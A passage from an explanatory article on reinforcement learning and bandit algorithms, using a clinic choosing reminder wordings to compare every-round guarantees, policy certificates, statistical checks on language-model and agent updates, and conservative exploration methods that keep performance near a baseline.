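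The better wording's bonus keeps shrinking as the system uses it. With a gap of 0.20, δ = 0.05 and results that always match the true success rates, the worse wording's bonus after 160 uses is 0.2002, so its upper bound is 0.0002 above the better wording's true success rate. The system goes back to the worse wording once the better wording's bonus has fallen below 0.0002, around the 226 millionth patient. That one use brings the worse wording's bonus below 0.20, so the system never uses it again.

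Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two options whose results don't vary by chance. For small enough gaps, lil'UCB still picks the worse option in some late round t, and that option's gap is at least of order t^(−1/4). For t = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for 1/√t. They leave open whether lil'UCB has some slower every-round guarantee.

The table compares the three algorithms at δ = 0.05 for wordings with true rates of 0.80 and 0.60, again assuming that the observed rates match the true ones.

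| Algorithm | Patients sent the worse wording, of the first 10,000 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination | 940 | None |
| UCB | 360 | In the long run, about 115 more each time the number of patients grows tenfold |
| lil'UCB | 124 | 37 more, the last around patient 226 million |

Elimination has the best every-round guarantee but sends the worse wording to the most patients. It loses about 188 successes, compared with 72 for UCB and 25 for lil'UCB. Elimination sends the two wordings equally often until there is enough evidence to choose between them, while the optimistic algorithms start favouring the better one long before the evidence could prove that it is better. Liu and colleagues mention that optimistic algorithms usually start with lower regret and that elimination overtakes them later. On these numbers, it overtakes UCB after roughly 30 million patients and never overtakes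 lil'UCB.

For hay fever tablets, the clinic should therefore choose lil'UCB. It sends the worse wording to 11 of the last 5,000 patients, but a gap of 0.20 for 11 people matters little compared with 163 more collected prescriptions. Elimination makes sense if a late mistake is much worse than an early one, perhaps because only the first patients are volunteers in a closely supervised trial.

### The price of settling for good

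Because elimination is permanent, a run that drops the better wording by mistake loses 0.20 successes per patient from then on. Dann and colleagues proved that this conflict between finite PAC bounds and slowly growing mean regret is unavoidable. Every-round guarantees imply finite PAC bounds, so they also conflict with slowly growing mean regret.

Their proof compares two situations that a learner can't reliably tell apart. In clinic A, the old wording succeeds with probability 0.70 and the new one with probability 0.60. In clinic B, the old wording performs the same, but the new one succeeds with probability 0.80. A learner with a finite PAC bound must, with probability at least 1 − δ, stop using the new wording in clinic A after at most N trials. The new wording fails half as often in clinic B (0.20 instead of 0.40) and succeeds more often, so any record of up to N trials is at least 1/2ᴺ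 times as likely there as in clinic A. A learner with such a record in clinic B behaves as it would in clinic A and permanently abandons the better wording. The probability of this is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Each such run loses an average of 0.10 successes per patient, so the mean regret in clinic B eventually grows linearly.

The argument applies to runs that never end. A clinic that knows it will serve 10,000 patients can set δ = 1/10,000, and wrong verdicts then reduce its successes by at most 0.2 on average. This setting widens the intervals, which delays the typical verdict from 940 trials of each wording to 1,280, and the delay loses 68 successes.

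That would not be worthwhile here, because the true chance of a wrong verdict is already far below 5%. The system would drop the better wording after 940 trials of each only if that wording did 0.20 worse in the trials when it is really 0.20 better, an error of about 19 standard deviations. The stated failure probability greatly exaggerates the risk because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible and the algorithm divides δ among infinitely many checks. A clinic of this size can therefore ignore the conflict between the two guarantees.

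### Making bad options rare instead of dropping them

Dann and colleagues' theorem covers learners that pick one action in each situation. A learner that randomizes its choices can avoid the conflict, at least if the clinic judges each policy by its expected result before the draw, which is how the current value is defined. The system can keep testing a wording for ever while both the probability of sending it and the gap shrink towards zero.

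Sending a random wording with some small probability p is an inefficient way to do this. After t patients, the system would have about pt results from random choices, enough to estimate a success rate to within about 1/√(pt). The random choices would also lower the expected success rate by about p. This loss equals the estimation error when p = t^(−1/3), which is 0.046 for the 10,000th patient, compared with 0.01 for 1/√t.

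*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* describes a better method, soft elimination, which tests a wording less often the worse it looks. The probability of sending wording i is

xᵢ = γ/(λ + sᵢ)

where sᵢ is how far its observed success rate is behind the best one, γ is a setting that shrinks like 1/√t, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected cost of testing the wording is its probability times its shortfall, which is always less than γ. With two wordings and γ = 0.01, the system sends a wording that looks 0.20 worse to about 5% of patients, and one that looks 0.02 worse to about 29%. Both cost less than 0.01 per patient. With high probability, the gap in every round is of order √(K/t), up to logarithms, which is as good as hard elimination.

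Soft elimination also works in some settings where dropping options doesn't. For example, a company setting prices against a competitor can judge a price only by seeing how it does against different replies. Some of those combinations may be bad for one of the companies, but a learner that had already dropped them could never finish the comparison. The same paper proves an every-round limit of order 1/√t for two-player zero-sum games in which both players see each other's actions.

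An even faster rate is possible on average. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2026) studies an algorithm that is popular because it has good regret bounds both when success rates are fixed and when they change arbitrarily. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each option's total losses. Once an option's losses are far enough above the best option's, the probability of choosing it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the scaled difference. The difference grows in proportion to t and the algorithm scales it by 1/√t, so the probability falls like 1/t. In the clinic, with a typical setting and accurate estimates, the system would send the worse wording to the 10,000th patient with a probability of about 1%, which gives a gap of 0.002.

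Zhan and colleagues prove that the mean gap over runs falls like 1/t. This is compatible with the 1/√t barrier because their result is for a fixed problem, and its constant grows rapidly as the options get closer together. In their 5,000 simulations of a million rounds each with five options, the mean gap fell like t^(−0.989). For two wordings 0.20 apart, however, the proven limit is about 46 million divided by t, times an unspecified constant. Unless that constant is very small, the limit is too large to be informative for a clinic with 10,000 patients, and the case for using the algorithm there rests on simulations.

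The result is also about the mean over runs, and individual runs can be far from it. To keep its estimates unbiased, the algorithm divides each observed loss by the probability with which it chose that option, so one failure of a wording it sends 1% of the time counts as 100 failures. If the mean gap at the 10,000th patient is 0.002, Markov's inequality still allows up to 1.3% of runs to be below the floor at that point. This bound applies only to that patient, while Liu and colleagues' guarantee has a single failure probability for all patients in the run.

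## Certificates computed before each episode

Every-round guarantees limit only the gap, using a formula fixed in advance. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues propose that the learning system use its own record just before each episode to compute an interval for the current value and an upper limit on the gap.

An optimistic system can do this with little extra work. Suppose the clinic's system puts an interval around each wording's observed success rate, using the radius r(n) from successive elimination, so that with probability at least 0.95 all the intervals are correct for all patients. It then sends the wording whose interval has the highest upper end. That wording's interval is the first certificate, and the interval's width is the second. When the intervals are correct, the upper end is at least the best wording's true success rate and the lower end is at most the chosen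 wording's true rate, so the gap between those two rates is no larger than the width.

If the true rates are again 0.80 and 0.60 and the observed rates match them, the better wording's certificate lies entirely above the floor of 0.65 after about 430 patients, and above the old reminder's 0.70 after about 1,000. The fixed formula needed about 89,000 trials of each option to guarantee the floor.

The system still goes back to the worse wording occasionally, because that wording's interval is wide. After about 4,200 patients, the certificates look like this:

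| Wording sent | How often | Interval for the success rate | Limit on the gap | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Nearly always | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Worse | About one patient in 170 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The clinic therefore gets a warning before the worse message goes out. The warning means only that the system can no longer rule out that this patient's chance is below the floor. It doesn't prove that the chance is that low, since 0.65 is well inside the interval. How the clinic should respond is part of the decision to continue, track or pause.

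### Valid certificates and useful ones

Dann and colleagues call their standard an IPOC bound, short for "individual policy certificates". Let Iₖ be the interval for episode k and εₖ the limit on the gap, which must be at least as large as the interval is wide. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certificates have to meet two conditions:

1. They are valid in every episode, so Vₖ lies in Iₖ and Δₖ ≤ εₖ for all k.
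2. They shrink. In the cumulative version, ε₁ + … + ε_T ≤ F(T, δ) for every T. In the mistake version, at most F(ε, δ) episodes have a certificate above ε, for every ε.

F is a formula that can also depend on the size of the problem, such as the number of options.

A system can satisfy validity alone by always outputting the interval from 0 to 1 and a gap limit of 1, but the clinic learns nothing from that. It can satisfy the second condition alone by always outputting a gap limit of 0. To satisfy both, it has to improve its policy, because valid certificates are at least as large as the gaps. If the certificates add up to at most 2√T, the regret is therefore at most 2√T as well. The mistake version similarly implies a uniform-PAC limit.

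An IPOC bound doesn't limit when wide certificates occur, so a system can issue one after years of good service. But the clinic can see the certificates, whereas it can't see the gaps. With a mistake bound, the system flags in advance every patient who may fall below the floor, along with others who would have been fine. The certificates concern expected results, so actual outcomes can still vary widely around them.

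A clinic that wants to stop learning and keep one policy can also use certificates to choose it. With a random draw from the clinic's 10,000 policies, the limit on the gap was 0.40 at 95% confidence. If the certificates for those policies add up to at most 200, the smallest is at most 0.02, and the clinic can keep the policy that had it. All the certificates hold together with probability 0.95, so picking the smallest doesn't make it less reliable. This works if every patient faces the same problem. If patients differ, a small certificate may only mean that the patient was an easy case.

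### Why past results flatter the chosen policy

More simply, the system could choose its policy by any method, and that policy's value could then be estimated from past results. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation because the results come from other policies. A standard method reweights those results. If earlier policies sent a friendly wording to one patient in ten and the new policy would send it to half, each result with that wording counts five times.

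The usual error bounds assume that the policy was chosen before anyone looked at the data. Suppose ten wordings all succeed with probability 0.70 and the clinic tries each on 100 patients. For each wording, it computes a lower limit on the success rate that has a 5% chance of being above the true rate, which happens when the wording gets unusually lucky. The system then picks the wording with the best results, whose observed rate is about 0.77 on average. Since all ten are equally good, this is simply the luckiest one, so its limit is too high whenever any of the ten limits is, which happens in about 40% of runs.

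The clinic can fix this by giving each of the ten limits a failure probability of 0.5%, so that all ten hold together with probability at least 95%. This is why the radius r(n) includes the number of wordings. But a treatment with 10 possible conditions, 5 visits and 4 actions has 4⁵⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to evaluate one by one.

Reweighting also requires earlier policies to have chosen at random, so that every action the new policy takes had some chance of occurring, but optimistic algorithms usually don't randomize. Dann and colleagues mention treating the whole record as if a single random policy had generated it, although this biases the estimates in a way that the standard analyses don't account for.

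Testing on fresh data would avoid this difficulty. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program, such as one that controls mobile network antennas. The buyer runs the fixed policy in independent test episodes, counts the failures and computes an exact upper limit on the failure probability. If 160 of 200 new patients collected their medicine, this method would put the success rate above about 0.75 with 95% confidence. However, the result would apply only until the policy was next updated.

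### Certificates for treatments with several visits

Dann and colleagues' main algorithm, ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates"), bounds the components that all policies share instead of evaluating policies one by one. It covers treatments with a fixed number of visits, H. At each visit the patient is in one of S conditions, and the system takes one of A actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The probability of each next condition depends only on the current condition and the action. A policy's value is its expected total reward, between 0 and H.

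Before each patient, ORLC goes through these steps:

1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each condition.
2. It estimates a model from the record, consisting of the average reward for each condition and action and the frequency with which each next condition followed.
3. It works backwards from the last visit. The optimistic value of an action is its estimated reward, plus the average optimistic value of the next visit according to the model, plus a margin for error. For the pessimistic value, ORLC uses the next visit's pessimistic values and subtracts the margin. It cuts off anything outside the possible range.
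4. In each condition, it chooses the action with the highest optimistic value and carries both values of that action back to the previous visit.
5. For the patient's condition at the first visit, it outputs the interval from the pessimistic to the optimistic value. The width of this interval is the limit on the gap.

Suppose a treatment has two visits and only the outcome at the second one counts. Working backwards, ORLC has already found that the second visit is worth between 0.80 and 0.90 if the illness is under control by then, and between 0.30 and 0.70 if it isn't. According to the model, a familiar drug gets the illness under control in 75% of patients, and the margin for error is 0.05. Its two values are

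0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.90

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.625

A rarely used drug does so in 50% of patients, with a margin of 0.15, which gives an optimistic value of 0.95 and a pessimistic value of 0.40. ORLC prescribes this drug because its optimistic value is higher than the familiar drug's 0.90, and it outputs the interval from 0.40 to 0.95. The familiar drug's pessimistic value of 0.625 would be a misleading lower limit, since this patient isn't getting that drug.

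The margins have to hold whichever policy the system picks. Reusing data again makes this difficult, because the value of later visits depends on the policy, and the system chooses the policy from the same data it uses to estimate the model. Earlier methods bounded the errors in all the estimated probabilities at once, which widens the margins by a factor of √S. With ten conditions (S = 10), they need about ten times as much data to reach the same precision.

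ORLC applies its main margin to the value of the best possible policy, which doesn't depend on the record. It also adds an allowance for how far the chosen policy might fall short of that value. The algorithm can compute this allowance because the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values bounds the shortfall.

The same technique tightens the optimistic values, so the system tries bad actions less often. On randomly generated problems with 20 conditions and 4 actions, ORLC approached the best policy sooner than two leading algorithms without certificates, including UBEV. Computing certificates therefore didn't slow learning, and it seems to have helped.

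### How many certificates stay wide

For ORLC, Dann and colleagues prove a mistake bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

With 10 conditions, 4 actions, 5 visits and ε = 0.5 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the first term is 10 × 4 × 25/0.25 = 4,000 and the second is 100 × 4 × 125/0.5 = 100,000.

The first term matches the best rate that any algorithm can achieve, up to logarithms, and it is the larger of the two when ε is small enough. In this example, that requires ε below 0.02, the value at which both terms equal 2.5 million. The second term dominates at any tolerance a hospital would plausibly set, so the optimal rate is a poor guide to how long the hospital would have to wait.

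The constants also affect how long the certificates stay uninformative. In the simpler of Dann and colleagues' two versions of ORLC, with δ = 0.05, an action needs about 95,000 tries in a given condition before its margin falls below 1, the largest reward for one visit. Until at least one action has had that many tries, every certificate is "between 0 and 5". One patient adds at most five tries, so at least the first 19,000 patients get this uninformative certificate. If the tries were spread evenly over all conditions and actions, the first 760,000 patients would get it.

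The more refined version has the same theoretical guarantee and far smaller margins. For the last visit, its margin falls to 0.1 after about 800 tries. It is the better starting point for anyone who wants to use ORLC, but even this version suits only small problems with many patients.

### A simulated change in the cases that arrive

If patients differ, the system can compute a certificate for each one, and an unusual patient may get a wide interval even when most patients get narrow ones. To test such certificates, Dann and colleagues simulated a problem with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps per episode. Each episode had ten numbers describing its context, such as a customer's background.

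Four of the ten features were rare for the first 2 million episodes and common for the next 2 million. A call centre would see a similar change if it suddenly got many calls about a regional power cut. The system had learned little about cases with the rare features, so its true gap jumped when they became common, and the certificates jumped too. Over the run, the correlation between certificates and true gaps was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The researchers could compute the true gaps because they had built the simulated world.

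The correlation shows that the certificates rose and fell with the gaps, but they could still have been much too large. In a second simulation, with 8 million one-step episodes, the correlation was 0.88, but only about 42% of the certificates above 0.2 belonged to policies with a true gap above 0.2. Dann and colleagues suggest that a company with automated customer service could cut its price when the certificate is high. If it had done so whenever the certificate passed 0.2, most of the discounts would have been unnecessary.

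Both simulations used ORLC-SI, a variant of ORLC for problems with contexts, which assumes that rewards and the chances of each next state depend linearly on the context. It has a cumulative bound, but Dann and colleagues prove that it can't have a mistake bound, because on some problems it keeps issuing wide certificates forever. As in UCB, the margin contains a logarithm that grows, here with the amount of data on an action across all contexts. If the system keeps giving a drug to one group of patients, the drug's margin for another group therefore slowly widens until the system tries the drug on that group again.

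A simple check for unfamiliar cases might also have caught the shift, but it would miss drops in performance that come from exploration. In a third simulation, with 100 options and no contexts, ORLC's certificates widened when the algorithm tried a bad option, even though the situation was not new.

The shift in the first simulation changed which cases arrived, but not how a given case responds to an action. If those responses change, the certificates can be wrong, and so can the guarantee for successive elimination.

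### Neural-network policies

ORLC relies on counting what happened in each condition. A robot controlled by a neural network is almost never in exactly the same situation twice, so such counts aren't useful. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is small enough, but lists guarantees for neural networks under checkable conditions as an open problem. He also warns that applying linear bounds to a neural network's internal features can create false confidence.

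*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the average value across a distribution of policies. The system fixes a prior distribution before it sees a batch of data. Afterwards it can switch to any other distribution, including one fitted to the same data, and the bound still holds, but with a margin that widens as the distance between the two distributions grows. The bound therefore accounts for the reuse of data without a separate limit for every policy.

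For long episodes, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has the form

average value ≥ estimated value − R · √(τ · (KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (T · (1 − γ²)))

Here T is the number of recorded episodes and R is the largest possible reward per step. KL is the distance from the prior. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the starting position no longer matters. The result is a lower limit on performance, but it doesn't limit the gap to the best possible policy because it contains no information about that policy.

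Zitouni and colleagues built this bound into a learning algorithm and used it to train four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) for a million steps each. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm recorded 100 new episodes and adjusted its distribution of policies to raise the lower limit. It then computed a certificate with δ = 0.1 from episodes it had set aside. The robots performed about as well as they did with SAC, the standard algorithm on which the new one is built.

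The certificates generally rose as the robots improved. Zitouni and colleagues report that those for HalfCheetah became informative within 100,000 steps. They show the gap between certified and measured performance only in charts, but the formula gives a rough idea of its size. With 100 episodes, their γ of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the largest possible value is about 99. If the distribution stayed at the prior, the margin would be 1.2 for a mixing time of 1, 11.5 for 100 and 36 for 1,000. A KL of 10 would more than double each margin.

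The weakest assumption also concerns the mixing time, which nobody knows for a complicated robot. The algorithm estimates it from how quickly the rewards stop being correlated, and if the estimate is too low, the certificate is too optimistic. Zitouni and colleagues reduce this risk by always using the largest estimate so far. They also assume that rewards stay within known limits after reweighting, which they enforce by capping large weights.

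Even if all the assumptions hold, the certificate doesn't quite bound the current value, because it covers an average over many networks, while the robot mostly acts with the one at the centre of the distribution. Ordinary training also changes that network for up to 20,000 steps between certificates. Each of the roughly 50 certificates in a run has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the theorem allows an average of five wrong ones per run, whereas an IPOC bound has a single failure probability for the whole run.

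### Large language models

The robots' networks are much smaller than language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies a model with 4 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With δ = 0.05, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy, but still 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before this training.

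Their bound accounts for the reuse of data with a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the training changed. Few short descriptions exist, so a model with a short one is less likely to score well by luck. With the 456,285 mathematics problems in their data, the penalty for a change of 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, is about 7 points of accuracy. An ordinary training update was on average about 15,000 times larger, and its penalty would be far more than 100 points. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model in the normal way, trained a second one with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded those numbers. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the original accuracy.

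Testing the model on new problems would often be better than using the compression method. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the guarantee no longer depends on the number of bits if nobody used the test problems to choose the model. With 4,096 new problems and 64 attempts at each, the certified accuracy would be within about 2.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy, for a model of any size and without compression. The compression method is mainly useful when all the available problems were used for training. Its guarantee applies only to tasks from the same source as the training data, and both methods certify a model that has finished training.

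A model that keeps changing needs a new check for each update, and choosing between several possible updates brings back the problem of the luckiest wording. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses it for agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. For all proposed changes to an agent together, it gives a lower limit on the gain and upper limits on the rate of failures and the loss of existing abilities. The margin for the gain is

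√(2vL/n) + 14L/(3(n − 1)), with L = ln(2M/α)

where M is the number of proposed changes, n the number of test tasks, v the observed variance and α the failure probability. With 20 changes, 200 tasks, a variance of 0.2 and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.27. A change would have to improve the success rate by more than 27 points in the test before the agent could be confident of any gain at all. With 2,000 tasks, about 5 points would be enough.

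A check that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, much as a certificate from 0 to 1 is always valid. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when agents can be arbitrary programs, no checking program can approve every real improvement and nothing else. IPOC bounds are possible because they cover much simpler problems and allow a small failure probability and some uninformative certificates.

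*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents TRUST, a method that accepts some bad updates in return for faster progress. It limits the share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. In tests on question answering and programming, 45.59% of the updates accepted by a simple comparison of scores made the agent worse. TRUST reduced this to 2.78%. But this limit is again a kind of average, so the version now in use may still be the result of a bad update.

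How long a certificate takes depends mostly on how close the system is to the limit it has to meet. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a method to certify when a language model trained by reinforcement learning may act. On average, the method needs at most 4(ln(1/δ) + 1)/m² cases, where m is the distance between the model's performance and the limit. With δ = 0.05, this bound is about 1,600 cases when m = 0.10 and 6,400 when m = 0.05. The paper proves that no sequential test can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

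## Keeping performance close to a known baseline while learning

If a certificate's lower limit is below the floor, the clinic can send its old reminder instead, which it knows succeeds with probability 0.70. But a new wording starts with a lower limit of zero, and the limit rises only if some patients get that wording, so a clinic that sent only certified messages would never learn about new wordings. Conservative exploration methods let a system depart from its baseline often enough to learn, while limiting how far it can fall behind the baseline.

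### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose website earns steady revenue under a strategy its engineers developed over years. The manager wants to try a learning algorithm, but the company can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time. If V₀ is the baseline's value and α the tolerated loss, the requirement is

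V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₜ ≥ (1 − α) · t · V₀ for every t

With α = 0.1, the clinic's expected successes must never fall below 0.63 per patient so far. The budget is the number of expected successes above this minimum. Each old reminder adds 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07 to the budget, so 1,000 old reminders build a budget of 70 successes. A message with no chance of success uses up 0.63, so the clinic could then send 111 such messages in a row. It would have 700 expected successes from 1,111 patients, just above the required 699.93.

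Like a regret bound, the constraint allows longer bad stretches after a longer good record. After sending 9,000 of the old reminders, the system could send 1,000 useless messages in a row without violating the constraint.

A fixed percentage also permits a total loss that grows with the number of patients, up to 700 successes for 10,000 patients. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected total loss against a baseline to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Such a limit doubles between the 100th patient and the 10,000th. The limit applies to the average over runs, so a particular clinic could lose more.

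All these constraints concern expected outcomes. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a constraint on actual outcomes is impossible to guarantee. Even the best wording fails with the first patient 20% of the time, and the clinic then has no successes when the constraint requires 0.63. Du, Wang and Huang, in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, constrain the actual rewards, but they assume a default option with a fixed reward, and the result of a text message varies. Garcelon and colleagues also reject a constraint on the mean over runs, because a system has data only from its own run and can't check that mean. They instead constrain the values of the policies used in that run, and allow a small probability of failure.

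They also point out that falling back on the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. In the simplified clinic, every patient is new. If the same patients got messages every month, an alarming wording might lead some to block the clinic's number, and the old reminder would then work less well for them than it used to.

### When to spend the budget

BudgetFirst, the simplest method that Wu and colleagues consider, uses the baseline until the budget covers the largest loss that the learning algorithm's regret bound permits, then lets the algorithm run freely. With the clinic's hypothetical regret limit of 200 for 10,000 patients, the clinic would first send 200/0.07, or 2,857, old reminders. If the best wording has a success rate of 0.80, this wait alone loses 286 successes, more than the regret limit of 200.

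Their better method, Conservative UCB, decides patient by patient:

1. An optimistic algorithm proposes a wording.
2. The system computes a lower limit for what the budget would be after sending it. For every new wording used so far, it counts only the lower end of the current interval.
3. If the limit is not negative, it sends the proposed wording. Otherwise it sends the old reminder, which adds 0.07 to the budget.

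Suppose there is one new wording, with a true success rate of 0.80, and the system uses the radius r(n) from successive elimination with K = 1. If the observed rates match the true rate, the largest shortfall the system has to allow for is about 9.5 successes, after roughly 75 uses of the new wording. About 135 old reminders cover this shortfall, but they produce 14 fewer successes than the new wording would have. After about 270 uses, the new wording's lower limit is above 0.63, and further uses start adding to the budget.

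A bad wording requires many more old reminders to offset it. If its success rate is 0.60, the system takes about 900 uses to reject it and needs about 1,670 old reminders to offset those uses. The true shortfall over those 900 patients is only 27 successes, which 385 old reminders would offset. The rest guard against the possibility that the wording is even worse.

The proven limits are far looser than these calculations. For the wording worth 0.80, Wu and colleagues' theorem limits the number of old reminders to about 52,000, in a clinic with 10,000 patients. The theorem is more informative about how the price grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret with K new wordings is

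√(KT) + K/(αV₀)

The first term is the usual regret without a constraint. The constraint adds a separate amount that hardly grows with the length of the run, whereas BudgetFirst multiplies the whole regret by about 1/(αV₀), or 14 in the clinic.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order K/(αV₀) in the worst case, even if it must meet the constraint only at the end of the run. But the constants in their lower bound are small, so for a clinic with 10,000 patients and one new wording, this term exceeds the ordinary lower bound on regret only when α is below about 0.2%. A clinic willing to risk a tenth of its successes therefore has little reason to expect the constraint to slow its learning much.

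### A floor for every patient

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the current policy's value to stay above the floor in every episode, with a single failure probability for the whole run. Surplus from earlier episodes can't offset a later shortfall, because it doesn't raise the next patient's chance of success. The paper's algorithms mix the baseline with the new policy.

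EpsMix does this with a lottery at the start of each episode. It picks the new policy with probability ρ and the baseline otherwise, and then keeps to that choice until the episode ends. If the new policy's lower limit is L, the mixture meets the clinic's floor of 0.65 when

ρ · L + (1 − ρ) · 0.70 ≥ 0.65

or ρ ≤ 0.05/(0.70 − L). For a new policy with a lower limit of 0.40, that is 0.05/0.30, so at most one patient in six may get it. The permitted share rises as evidence accumulates:

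| Lower limit for the new policy | Largest share of patients who may get it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.40 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.55 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.65 or more | All |

Learning can start in the first row because one patient in 14 can get a completely untested wording. This is much like testing a new web page on a small percentage of visitors, a common practice that Wu and colleagues mention. EpsMix adds a rule for when to raise the percentage.

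StepMix is meant for treatments with several visits. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h visits and the new policy after that, and finds the smallest h whose lower limit still meets the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.65 and, in a five-visit treatment, the lower limit is 0.67 with four baseline visits and 0.61 with three. These two policies differ only at the fourth visit, so StepMix uses the baseline for the first three visits and the new policy at the fifth. At the fourth, it uses the new policy with probability (0.67 − 0.65)/(0.67 − 0.61), or one in three, which brings the lower limit to exactly 0.65. With only one decision per patient, as in the messaging clinic, StepMix and EpsMix are the same.

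Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on small simulated problems with five states, five actions and three steps, averaging over ten runs. Neither fell below the floor, while a comparable algorithm without a constraint did in the early episodes. Both stayed at the baseline's level for a while before improving, and this period was longer when the floor was stricter.

### What the floor costs

The table compares the rules for a clinic with one new wording worth 0.80, under the same assumptions as before. The third row sets α to 0.05/0.70, so that the cumulative constraint and the lottery both use 0.65.

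| Rule | Old reminders before the new wording takes over | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| BudgetFirst, 0.63 on average | 2,857 | 286 |
| Conservative UCB, 0.63 on average | 135 | 14 |
| Conservative UCB, 0.65 on average | 225 | 22 |
| Lottery, 0.65 for every patient | 725 | 73 |

Protecting every patient takes about three times as many patients as protecting the average, because the system can't use good results from earlier patients to offset the risk to later ones. It takes about 1,080 patients to collect the 360 results needed to prove that the new wording performs above the minimum allowed level.

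The known rates for treatments with H visits, S conditions and A actions are below. They omit constants, logarithms and some smaller terms. Δ₀ is the baseline's gap, and κ is the distance from the baseline down to the floor.

| Setting | Regret after T episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | √(H³SAT) |
| StepMix and EpsMix, floor in every episode | √(H³SAT) + H³SAΔ₀/κ² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, cumulative constraint | √(H³SAT) + H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) |

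The lower bound comes from *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The bound also applies to the stricter constraint, since an algorithm that meets the floor in every episode also meets it on average. Li and colleagues call their result near-optimal because the main term is the same in all three rows.

They also describe the extra term as matching the lower bound up to a constant. The ratio between the two is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which is 3 with the clinic's values of Δ₀ = 0.10 and κ = 0.05. With a floor of 0.69 it would be 11, so the match is close only when the floor is well below the baseline.

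The extra loss from the constraint can also exceed the main term for a very long time. Suppose the hospital with 10 conditions, 4 actions and 5 visits has a baseline 0.5 below the best policy and a floor another 0.25 below that. One of the smaller terms in Li and colleagues' theorem multiplies the number of conditions by 1/κ. With that term included, the extra loss is about 140,000, and the main term becomes as large only after 3.9 million patients. By this formula, a hospital would never see enough patients for "the same rate as without a constraint" to apply, although the simulations suggest that the actual extra loss is much lower.

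### The patients who get the unproven policy

Random selection meets the floor only on average. In the one-in-six mixture, five patients have a success probability of 0.70, and the sixth may have one as low as 0.40. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy EpsMix selects may fall below the floor, and that their guarantee holds only when averaged over the random selection.

This fits the definition of the current value. Before the draw, all six patients have the same prospects, and nobody has been singled out for worse treatment. But the system itself makes the draw, and afterwards the clinic knows which patient is getting the unproven message and could still send the old reminder instead. The same arithmetic would also allow the clinic to permanently send nothing to one patient in 14, since 13/14 of 0.70 is 0.65, though few managers who set a floor of 0.65 would think this met it.

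The best defence of the lottery is that somebody has to get an untested message before anyone can know how well it works. Suppose the new wording's true success rate is 0.40. With the same intervals, an optimistic system needs about 72 uses to reject it, whatever rule protects the other patients, and those uses result in about 22 fewer successes. The lottery spreads them over about 970 patients, whereas a cumulative budget could allow them all in a row. Spreading them out helps if results arrive late, because fewer patients get the bad wording while results are pending, but it does little to reduce the total number who get it.

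A floor that holds only before the draw seems acceptable for hay fever tablets, and a clinic that accepts a lottery there might as well use the cumulative constraint and lose fewer successes. For insulin, the floor has to hold for the message each patient actually gets, so the clinic would need another source of evidence to show that the lower limit for that message is above the floor.

### Small changes instead of a lottery

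Sometimes a system can get that evidence by making small changes to the baseline. A doctor who wants to know whether a higher dose works better can raise everyone's dose slightly, which a clinic choosing between two wordings can't do. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use this idea to keep the expected reward of every single action above (1 − α) times the baseline's. While their system knows too little, it plays

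(1 − ρ) · baseline action + ρ · random direction

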